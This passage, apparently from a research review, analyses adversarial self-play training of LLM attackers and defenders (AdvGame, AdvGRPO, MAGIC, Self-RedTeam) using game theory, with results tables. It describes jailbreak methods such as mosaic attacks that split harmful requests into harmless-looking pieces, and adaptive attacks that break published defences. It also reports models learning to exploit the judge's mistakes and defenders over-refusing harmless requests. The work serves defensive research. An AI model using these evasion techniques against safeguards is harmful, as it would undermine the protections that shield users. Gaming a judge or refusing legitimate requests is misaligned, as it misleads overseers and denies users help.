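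An invented example shows why the sign of the coupling matters. Role-play and encoding attacks each succeed 50% of the time at first. A developer trains the defender against role-play attacks until they succeed 10% of the time, then does the same for encoding attacks. Whenever training raises the log odds of resisting one class of attack by 1, it changes the log odds of resisting the other by the coupling.

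| Coupling | After training against role-play | After then training against encoding |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | Role-play 10%, encoding 25% | Role-play 6%, encoding 10% |
| 0 | Role-play 10%, encoding 50% | Role-play 10%, encoding 10% |
| −0.5 | Role-play 10%, encoding 75% | Role-play 37%, encoding 10% |

With a positive coupling, robustness spreads to attacks the defender wasn't trained against, like general resistance in biology. With a negative coupling, the defender partly forgets its old defence, though not necessarily permanently. If the developer keeps alternating at a coupling of −0.5, the neglected class's success rate rebounds to 37%, then 20%, then 14%, and both classes eventually stay near 10%. Every gain against one class causes an equal loss against the other only at a coupling of −1. So an old attack that starts working again doesn't prove that the two defences are incompatible,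 because the developer may have trained against the attacks one after another instead of together.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with an extreme negative coupling. They gave it the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B, and taught it to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model played each about half the time. They then used GRPO to reward correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Accuracy on B fell because training had selected Alice, who refuses those questions, not because the model had lost the ability to answer them.

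Barzdukas and colleagues found the same collapse in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It also occurred without labels, when the two groups of questions came from different datasets. Because they created the coupling deliberately, the experiment shows that training can destroy an unrelated behaviour this way, but does not measure how often this happens.

The result also suggests how part of the evolutionary analogy could be kept. Alice and Bob behave like competing types, but each type is a bundle of responses, and selection for one response also spreads the others. Genes close together on a chromosome spread in a similar way. However, nobody knows in advance which responses are bundled together in an ordinary language model.

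Coupling can also cause over-refusal. If a defender learns to refuse harmful requests presented as fiction, it may start refusing requests for ordinary stories.

### How AdvGame trains its two models

AdvGame (Paulus et al., ICML 2026) tests many of these issues in real language models. It uses separate networks for attacker and defender, so the two roles are not coupled, but different attacks can still be coupled to each other, as can different defences.

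In Paulus and colleagues' method, the attacker writes two versions of each seed request, and the defender writes two responses to each version. A judge model rejects any version that changes the seed's meaning, then compares the defender's responses in pairs. It picks the response that deflects more if the seed is harmful, for instance by offering safe information on a related subject, and the more helpful response if the seed is harmless.

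The judge also compares the attacker's two versions, based on the defender's better response to each. In this comparison, it swaps the criteria for harmful and harmless seeds, which removes the attacker's incentive to provoke gibberish.

Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser while keeping the model close to a reference. For a policy with a separate score for each output, DPO on the policy's own samples initially has the same form as the ordinary gradient. An output's payoff is then how often it beats the policy's other outputs, and its update still includes its own probability as an extra factor.

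Paulus and colleagues also keep a running average of each model's weights. The averaged models write the attacks and responses used in training and are also the final product.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows attack success on three sets of jailbreaks, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
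|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% |

Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum system with one model in both roles, reduced attack success against Qwen only as far as 16.8% on HarmBench and 41.1% on WildJailbreak. AdvGame also preserved general ability, including scores on knowledge and instruction-following tests.

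The Llama results are less impressive. The defender stopped answering almost three in ten of the harmless requests, and its resistance to the DAN jailbreaks barely improved. Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to a weaker attacker, which rarely produced difficult harmless requests for the defender to train on.

Those test sets contain fixed prompts, so Paulus and colleagues also tried attack methods that adapt to the defender. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, produce readable prompts. Training reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. A third method, GCG, needs access to the model's weights and often produces unreadable text. Training reduced its success rate from 61.6% to 25.3%, a slightly worse result than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts at each request, succeeded 55.6% of the time against the original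 Qwen and 11.3% of the time against the trained defender.

The defender hadn't trained against PAIR, TAP or GCG, so its resistance to them must have come from training against other attacks. This is good evidence of positive coupling between many kinds of attack. The smaller effect on GCG and on Llama's DAN results suggests that the coupling is weaker for attacks that don't resemble those used in training.

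### What contributed to AdvGame's success

Paulus and colleagues retrained Qwen with parts of the method changed or removed. The table gives attack success for each version.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
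| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The system is an arms race because the attacker learns to win, but this made the smallest difference. When the attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format, HarmBench results hardly changed, while attack success on WildJailbreak roughly doubled. The arms race therefore probably helped, but most of the reduction from the original model's 69.6% came without it. Researchers shouldn't assume that a defender is robust because it co-evolved with an attacker.

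Having the judge score responses one at a time had a larger effect. Both models appeared to earn better rewards, but actual safety got worse. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. This problem doesn't arise with a payoff table in evolutionary game theory, because a strategy's payoff is by definition its success.

### Why the averaging result doesn't confirm the theory

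Removing the averaged weights did the most damage. For several reasons, this result is only weakly connected to the theorem that time averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games even while the players cycle.

The theorem applies to averaged strategies, while AdvGame averages weights. A network with the average of two sets of weights doesn't generally behave like a mixture of the two original networks. AdvGame also isn't zero-sum.

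The kind of average matters too. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) compared two kinds in simple games whose payoffs are linear in each player's parameters. A plain average over all of training converges, while an exponential average, which gives older values less weight, keeps cycling, though the cycles shrink as its memory lengthens. The average retains about 85% of the original swing if its memory is a tenth as long as the cycle, and about 16% if it is as long as the cycle.

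AdvGame uses an exponential average with what Paulus and colleagues call a decay rate of 0.95. This usually means that each update keeps 95% of the old average, so the average mainly reflects the last 20 or so updates in a run of up to 1,000. Their printed formula instead gives 95% of the weight to the newest model, so earlier models would have almost no effect. Under either reading, the average would barely smooth out a cycle lasting hundreds of updates.

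Paulus and colleagues based their averaging on an algorithm that plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, not on a need to smooth out cycles. They used the running average as a practical substitute for that mixture. In theory, the averaging is therefore closer to a pull towards a reference than to a time average. But even if each update keeps 95% of the old average, the reference model's share falls below 1% within 100 updates.

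AdvGame's GRPO version provides the strongest evidence against a general benefit from averaging. When the averaged models generated its training data, attack success rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO is designed to learn from a model's current outputs, whereas DPO can learn from older ones. Averaging probably helped DPO by steadying its training data, as Paulus and colleagues suggest.

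The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two uses of the averaged models, since removing them changed both the training data and the final models. A cleaner test would train with the current models and average their weights only at the end. If cycling were the main problem, the averaged defender should still do better than the individual checkpoints.

### Is GRPO unstable?

Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO's rewards fluctuated strongly and ended up lower than DPO's. On Llama, the GRPO defender reduced attack success to 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, the best results of any version. But it answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, so over-refusal accounted for much of its apparent safety. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or rewards might have solved the problem.

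Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft then successfully trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, in a system called AdvGRPO. They score several qualities separately, such as whether a response is harmful and whether an attack is faithful to its goal, and standardise the scores before combining them. The attacker trains alone first, and the two models then take turns of ten steps each. In their main run, rewards fluctuated as the models adapted to each other, then settled after about 500 steps, and the defender remained helpful.

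They also removed these features one at a time and ran each version three times, for 300 steps per run. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of attack success across runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 |
| Scores combined before standardising | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 |
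| Attacker doesn't train alone first | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |

Every version trained stably, so GRPO is not inherently unstable in this setting. But none of the three features alone explains why AdvGRPO succeeded where AdvGame's GRPO version struggled. The systems also differ in their judges, rewards and training data, and AdvGRPO trains only a small set of added weights. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

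With standard deviations of up to 17 percentage points between runs, three runs are too few to establish that training the attacker first improves results on WildJailbreak. For the same reason, the eight-point benefit of a learning attacker in AdvGame could be partly luck.

It is also hard to say which system produces the better defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that attacks on their best defender succeed 4.7% of the time on HarmBench, the same as for AdvGame's, and 21.2% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for AdvGame's. But they copied the AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues, and the two groups' measurements differ even for the same original model. Attacks on that model succeed 18.8% of the time on HarmBench in one paper and 31.6% in the other.

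This mismatch undermines one of AdvGRPO's apparent advantages. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker answers 95.6%, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame. But the original model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues' tests, so neither method made much difference to over-refusal on XSTest.

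The comparison between AdvGRPO's own defenders is more reliable. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced attack success from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. However, the defender also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests (88.8% instead of 95.6%). On DAN, attack success fell only from 25.7% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the drop was small because their attackers settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request, which left the defender with little practice against others.

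## Who moves first, and what an equilibrium defender guarantees

A chat model reads each prompt before it answers, so the evolutionary model's assumption that both sides move simultaneously fails. Letting the defender move second can remove the reason for the cycle. But once a developer releases a model, the attacker moves second, because attackers can study the model for as long as they like.

### The order of moves

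In the game with two attacks and two guards, attack A succeeds 10% of the time against guard 1 and 80% against guard 2. Attack B succeeds 60% of the time against guard 1 and 20% against guard 2. The attacker's overall success rate depends on what each side knows when it chooses.

| Defender | Best attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses guard 1 | B | 60% |
| Always uses guard 2 | A | 80% |
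| Uses guard 1 at random 55% of the time | Either | 41.8% |
| Identifies the attack, then chooses a guard | B | 20% |

A Stackelberg game is a contest in which one side commits first and the other responds. The defender concedes at least 60% if it has to commit to a single guard, but only 20% if the attacker commits first. Randomising helps a defender that can't see the attack, because attackers can't exploit its choice. It doesn't help a defender that can see the attack, since guard 1 is always better against A and guard 2 against B.

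A defender that identifies the attack also removes the cause of the cycle. In the original game, attack A returned because guard 1 became less common while A was rare. This defender uses guard 1 against A however rare A becomes. It never does worse than either fixed guard, so the populations should settle, as they do when one guard is simply better than the other.

If the defender misidentifies one attack in ten, B succeeds 24% of the time. Mixing then helps the defender again, although the best mixture lowers the rate only to 23.6%. Old attacks can also start working again because training a network on one attack can change its answers to others. The defender may lose the ability to handle an old attack even if keeping it would not have made it worse at anything else.

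### Identical prompts from different senders

Seeing the prompt doesn't help when attackers and harmless users send the same one. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and every harmless user sends a certain ambiguous prompt. Attackers either copy that prompt or use another attack that succeeds 20% of the time. The defender gains 1 for helping a harmless user, loses 2 for helping an attacker, and gets 0 for refusing. If x is the share of attackers who copy the prompt and p is the share of ambiguous prompts that the defender answers, the replicator equations are

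x′ = x(1 − x)(p − 0.2)

p′ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2x)

When the defender answers the prompt more often, more attackers copy it, which makes answering less worthwhile. The populations therefore circle a point where half the attackers copy the prompt and the defender answers it 20% of the time. At that point, the defender refuses 80% of the harmless users.

Attackers can create ambiguous prompts deliberately by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, call this a mosaic attack. They consider a prompt that completes an attack in one conversation but is a legitimate question in another. They prove that a defender that sees only the current prompt can prevent every such attack only by always refusing that prompt, which means refusing the harmless user too.

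Memory helps because earlier messages may distinguish the two conversations. But *Reflections and Fragments* also proves that no fixed number of recent prompts is enough in general, because the piece that distinguishes them may lie further back. A running summary can be enough if it records which relevant pieces have appeared. With m pieces, there can be 2ᵐ combinations to distinguish, which takes m bits of memory. Deciding whether a new prompt completes an attack may be much harder than remembering the old ones. If the defender can only query a black box about whether a given combination is harmful, it may have to check every combination.

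### The safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that, at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of their game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The game is zero-sum, and the defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe answer.

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
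2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1. An equilibrium attacker must already do at least this well, so the defender's average reward is −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything instead and average 0.
4. The defender would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof also covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to them. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the result only for prompts that the equilibrium attacker sends.

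However, the guarantee for unsent prompts is weaker if the defender chooses its answers at random. Suppose the equilibrium attacker sends only harmful prompts for which no answer scores higher than refusing, so the defender averages 0. The attacker will not switch to another prompt as long as the defender averages at least 0 on that one too. If refusing is also the best answer to the unsent prompt, the defender can never answer it unsafely, because no other answer could offset the unsafe answer's score of −1. But if the prompt has a safe and useful answer that scores 1, the defender could give that answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, averaging 0. The attacker wouldn't gain by switching, and the defender has no reason to improve its answer to a prompt it never receives.

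### A guarantee for every answer

Wen and colleagues close this gap in MAGIC by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind that requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. They assume that every prompt has some response, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0, and prove that every answer the defender gives in equilibrium then has a reward of at least 0.

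The proof handles each prompt separately. The defender's best response must average at least as much reward as the fallback, which earns at least 0. It can include only answers with the highest available reward, because any worse answer would lower the average. Each of those answers therefore earns at least 0.

The table of two attacks and two guards shows the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a subgame-perfect one. If all attackers use B, a Nash equilibrium doesn't require the defender to use its best guard against A, as long as A would succeed no more than 20% of the time. Subgame perfection does require the best guard, which limits A's success rate to 10%.

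The attacker plays no part in Wen and colleagues' proof, so the result doesn't need a zero-sum game. It could also apply to rewards like those of Paulus and colleagues if they met the same condition. But the theorem is close to a restatement of its premise, since a defender that gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt will not give an unsafe one when a safe one scores higher. Training such a defender is the difficult part, and in practice the attacker is used to find the prompts on which the defender still falls short.

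### Always refusing can be an equilibrium

A defender can satisfy the Nash guarantee and still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the idealised reward in Liu and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer beats refusing, and the defender refuses everything. The defender scores 0 and can't do better against these prompts. The attacker can't do better either, because a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt. An ideal defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones perfectly would also be in equilibrium with this attacker and score 0, so the equilibrium payoff doesn't distinguish the two defenders.

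This equilibrium holds only because the attacker never sends a harmless prompt. Subgame perfection rules it out, since refusing is not the best response to a harmless prompt that has a useful answer. The rewards Self-RedTeam uses in practice also rule it out, because refusing a harmless prompt earns the defender less than refusing a harmful one. An attacker facing a defender that always refuses would therefore do best to send harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them.

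Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds for this reason. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues make half of each batch of requests to their defender harmless, and they weight helpfulness and safety equally in its reward.

The rewards that Liu and colleagues actually use include terms that the theorem leaves out. They treat these terms as approximate constraints on the players. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say that the theorem then applies without change. But the proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint on the defender forbids. A repaired proof would require a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, and no such defender exists if some harmful and harmless prompts are identical.

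Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, who co-wrote Self-RedTeam, later joined some of its critics to write *Reflections and Fragments*. The paper accepts that equilibrium alone doesn't make a defender useful, and instead proposes choosing, among all defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. This gives safety absolute priority, so ambiguous prompts can severely reduce helpfulness. If every useful conversation depends on an ambiguous prompt, a defender without memory has a worst-case helpfulness of zero.

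### Conditions that training may not meet

Both theorems assume that the defender always has a safe way to refuse. That assumption is reasonable for a single question, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started. In a mosaic attack, a late refusal may also be useless because the earlier answers have already given the attacker enough information.

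The theorems also define a safe answer as one that the judge scores as safe. Zero-sum training is poor at exposing harmful answers that the judge wrongly approves, because the attacker is rewarded as if its attack had failed and learns to avoid those prompts. An outside attacker would count the same answers as successes.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that it will. An approximate equilibrium would give a weaker guarantee. If neither side could gain more than 0.05 by changing strategy, no purely harmful prompt could succeed more than 10% of the time. But to check that condition, a developer would have to search all possible prompts for a better attack. A training run shows only that the current attacker has stopped finding one. Yu and colleagues adopt MAGIC's theorem as an ideal, but argue that real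 training drifts into local optima.

### How MAGIC trains, and how well it works

Wen and colleagues first had to teach their attacker to rewrite harmful requests, because an ordinary safety-trained model usually refused. They gave it example rewrites in 20 styles, with reasoning written by another language model to explain each one. The attacker and defender then trained jointly on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds, taking turns learning by GRPO.

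The attacker's turn only approximates the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game. A leader would choose prompts by anticipating the defender's best response, but this attacker learns from the current defender's answers, so it learns to exploit even weaknesses that the defender's next turn will remove. Alternating turns can therefore keep the two models adapting to each other's latest changes until the defender is close to its best response on every prompt.

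The table shows attack success against Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3Guard, the judge in the upper rows, also supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training.

| Test | Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| DAN | Qwen3Guard | 32.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | Qwen3Guard | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
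| HarmBench, plain requests | GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| HarmBench with GCG | GPT-4o | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| HarmBench with PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| HarmBench with TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| HarmBench with AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC beats Self-RedTeam on every test here, but the size of its improvement depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard give similar results for the original model's answers to plain HarmBench requests, but GPT-4o labels about seven times as many of the MAGIC defender's answers harmful as Qwen3Guard does. The defender may have learned to give answers that its training judge rates as safe. That can't fully explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam shows a similar one and its published models were trained with a different judge, WildGuard.

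The Qwen2.5-7B defender still answered 96.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests, down from 99.2%. Safety training reduced the 14B model's compliance more, from 100% to 94.4% on the same test and from 93.6% to 88.8% on XSTest. Conversations with several turns remained a serious weakness. X-Teaming, an attack method that plans over a whole conversation and tries ten strategies per request, succeeded on 85.4% of requests to the 7B defender, compared with 94.9% for the original model.

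Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The learning attacker made a difference, but not in the way one might expect.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Defender trained without an attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker frozen throughout | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
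| Attacker starts without example attacks | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Every reduced version blocked more of these attacks than the full method did, so comparing attack success alone would have favoured the wrong version. The benefit of a skilled, learning attacker was less over-refusal, probably because such an attacker also produces more varied harmless prompts for the defender to train on.

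When Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, the attackers improved at first, the defenders caught up, and the results levelled off. They call this an equilibrium. It can't be the one in their theorem, where no attack succeeds, because nearly a fifth of WildJailbreak attacks still worked according to the training judge. The attacker may simply have stopped finding better attacks.

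### Can one model attack itself?

Wen and colleagues used separate models for attacker and defender because they expected the opposing objectives to conflict in shared weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that a single model playing both roles collapses into "self-consistency", where its attacks no longer challenge its own defences.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that when one set of weights is trained to both attack and defend, the updates conflict and leave a model that is mediocre in both roles. When an attack fails, training makes the defender's answer more likely and the attack less likely, so the model stops producing prompts it can already handle. When an attack works, training makes the attack more likely and the defender's answer less likely.

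The mathematics doesn't show that this has to happen. La Malfa and colleagues define the two objectives as exact opposites for a single policy, so taken literally, the full gradients would cancel and the model would learn nothing. But the update they analyse credits each role only for its own output, as real training does, and doesn't cancel. The first half of the argument isn't specific to shared weights, because a separate attacker would also abandon attacks that fail. The outcome depends on how strongly updates for one role change behaviour in the other. The analysis leaves out the different instructions the model receives in each role, which in principle allow it to learn both roles.

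*Be Your Own Red Teamer*, which also uses one model for both roles, treats the same conflict between the roles as a benefit because it forces the model to become both a creative attacker and a robust defender. Liu and colleagues found that they had to standardise the advantages for each role separately, which they consider critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards. The conflict therefore needs attention, but experiments must determine how severe it is.

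La Malfa and colleagues tested it with Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights. The two roles then affect each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange.

Separate adapters produced stronger attackers than Self-RedTeam did. La Malfa and colleagues ran each attacker on 100 harmful requests against the original model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. With a 3-billion-parameter model, attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 24% and 9%. Part of the difference at the smaller size arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often failed at the basic task, writing comments about improving the prompt instead of an attack.

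The evidence about defenders is weaker. When each system's attacker faced the other's defender, the adapter-based attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time at the two sizes, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's shared-model defender is much more permissive. But the adapter-based attackers were far more successful than Self-RedTeam's against the original model too. Relative to that baseline, Self-RedTeam's 7B defender cut attack success by a quarter and the adapter-based one by a third. With only 100 requests per test, that difference could easily be chance.

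On standard safety tests, the advantage of separating the attacker and defender roles shrank as the models grew. With the 3B model, 72.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the adapter-based defender and 88.5% against Self-RedTeam. With the 14B model, 70.6% succeeded against the adapter-based defender and 66.1% against Self-RedTeam, which also did better on five of the seven measures of harmful refusal. Larger models may have more capacity to keep the two roles separate.

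The comparison also changes both whether the attacker and defender are separate and how many weights are trained. Self-RedTeam updates all of a model's weights, while adapters update only a few per cent as many. Training a single adapter in both roles would show how much of the difference comes from separating the roles.

### Attackers who adapt after release

A released model can't learn from attacks until its developer updates it, so the developer commits to a policy first and attackers respond. An ideal defender would lose nothing by moving first, because it already has the best answer to every prompt. In the table of guards, it would still concede only 20%. Moving first matters a great deal for a real model, because attackers can search for its worst prompts, while a benchmark averages over prompts collected earlier.

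Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 67% of the time. If a defender randomises and limits each attempt to a 41.8% chance, at least one of five succeeds 93% of the time. A mixed strategy that is optimal for a single encounter therefore gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in this way. They kept each defence fixed and gave the attacker knowledge of its design and plenty of computing power. The attacks came from four families:

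- gradient methods, which use the model's internal calculations to adjust the text of an attack;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model suggests mutations of the attacks that have worked best so far;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence against prompt injection marks trusted text, and another repeats the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A third defence adds an optimised instruction to the prompt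 to prevent jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited errors in the scoring. They chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and used different tests for different defences, so their results aren't a ranking of the defences. They set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and a defence that makes attacks require more resources may still have practical value.

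Three of the 12 defences trained the model itself on adversarial examples, which came from fixed rules and optimisation procedures rather than from an attacker that kept learning alongside the defender. The failure of these defences therefore shows the weakness of training against a prepared set of attacks, but not whether training the attacker and defender jointly does better. Wallace and colleagues report that joint training improves robustness on held-out tests.

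MAGIC's results suggest that its defender, though improved, is still far from secure. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the frozen 7B defender more than half the time, and X-Teaming succeeded on most requests. Both are general-purpose methods that had not been adapted to MAGIC. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluations relying on such methods are too easy, so an attacker designed for this defender would probably succeed more often.

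A developer also has to choose which checkpoint to release. Bullwinkel and colleagues pick the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levels off, because further training may overfit the defender to that attacker's narrow range of strategies. This is a sensible stopping rule but a poor measure of safety, because the attacker's reward also levels off when the attacker gets stuck. A better test would be to freeze the chosen defender and train a new attacker against it from scratch.

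## When new attacks keep appearing

The replicator equation can make an attack more or less common, but it can't introduce a new one. An attack's share grows in proportion to its current size, so a share of zero stays at zero however well the attack would do. Mutation, as modelled so far, doesn't solve this, because it only moves players between strategies already in the payoff table. Biological models of evolving traits do produce new variants, but usually by small steps along a fixed scale, whereas a language model can write any text.

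### An attack from outside the table

In the game with two attacks and two guards, attacks succeed 41.8% of the time at equilibrium. Suppose someone invents attack C, which succeeds 70% of the time against either guard.

If 0.1% of attackers adopt C while the populations are at equilibrium, C spreads to half of all attackers in about 25 time units because its success rate is 28 percentage points higher. One small loop of the old cycle takes roughly as long. Attack B dies out because C is better against both guards. Attack A does better than C only while fewer than one defender in seven has guard 1, and when A spreads, so does guard 1. Eventually every attacker uses C, and attacks succeed 70% of the time.

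The old equilibrium no longer applies, because its mixture of guards was the best one against A and B, but every mixture concedes 70% to C. The defenders can recover only by inventing a new guard. If attacks as strong as C arrived every 20 time units, the populations would never complete the predicted cycle, so the cycle depends on inventions being rare.

A trained policy gives every text some probability, so no attack has a share of exactly zero. If C starts with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the replicator equation predicts that it will reach 50% in about 330 time units. In practice, the model would never produce C, so it couldn't learn from C directly. C can still emerge if training on similar outputs raises its probability, and this coupling between outputs is what allows a trained attacker to invent new attacks.

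### Extending the list with double oracle

The double oracle algorithm handles a long list of strategies by starting with a short list and extending it. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace it to a 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues on robust planning.

1. List a few strategies for each side and fill in their payoff table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.
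3. For each side, search the full game for the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add any strategy that does better than the current equilibrium and return to step 2. If neither side finds one, stop.

Suppose the full game contains attack C and a guard 3. Against guard 3, C succeeds 10% of the time, and A and B each succeed 50% of the time. The algorithm then needs three rounds.

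| Round | Strategies listed | Attack success at equilibrium | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B; guards 1, 2 | 41.8% | Attack C, which succeeds 70% of the time |
| 2 | A, B, C; guards 1, 2 | 70% | Guard 3, which cuts C's success to 10% |
| 3 | A, B, C; guards 1, 2, 3 | 45.2% | None |

Guard 3 isn't worth adding in the first round because it is worse than the existing mixture against A and B. In the final equilibrium, 41% of defenders have guard 3 and the rest keep guards 1 and 2. If all defenders had switched to guard 3 to stop C, attackers could have returned to A or B and succeeded half the time. Keeping the old strategies on the list prevents this kind of forgetting.

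*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to strategies that are whole trained policies. In this version, called policy-space response oracles, researchers use reinforcement learning to search for an approximate best response and estimate the payoffs from simulated games. They can also choose how to weight the opponents on the list. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives iterated best response, which resembles training attacker and defender in turns. Equal weights give fictitious play, and Nash equilibrium weights give double oracle.

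Lanctot and colleagues tested, among other weighting rules, the replicator equation with a minimum share for every policy. The minimum ensures that new policies also train against opponents that the equilibrium would ignore. The replicator equation only reweights known strategies, and reinforcement learning supplies new ones.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to language models. After n rounds they have n attackers, n defenders, and an n-by-n table of results for each pairing. They also reward new attackers for producing text that differs in meaning from earlier attackers' text.

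### Why the guarantee says little about text

Double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game. In each round, the algorithm either stops or adds a strategy that wasn't on the list, and there are only finitely many strategies to add. When it stops, neither side can gain by switching to any other strategy in the full game.

But the algorithm may have to list every strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example, because its only equilibrium uses all three moves. Bighashdel and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in some games with hidden information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. This number is finite, so the theorem applies, but the worst case would take too long for any developer to run.

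The guarantee also depends on the search in step 3. If the search had missed attack C in the first round, the algorithm would have stopped at 41.8% and appeared to have solved the game. Bighashdel and colleagues note that an approximate search gives a lower bound on how much a player could gain by switching. They call a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium when nobody has managed to improve on it with the computing power available.

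*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves convergence for some infinite games too, but the payoffs must change continuously with the strategies. Text doesn't meet this condition, since changing one word in a prompt can turn a refusal into an answer.

Double oracle can still finish quickly if the equilibrium needs only a few strategies. Whether that holds for language models depends on how many attacks differ in ways that matter to the defender, which has to be measured.

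### What an attacker tried after its favourite attack stopped working

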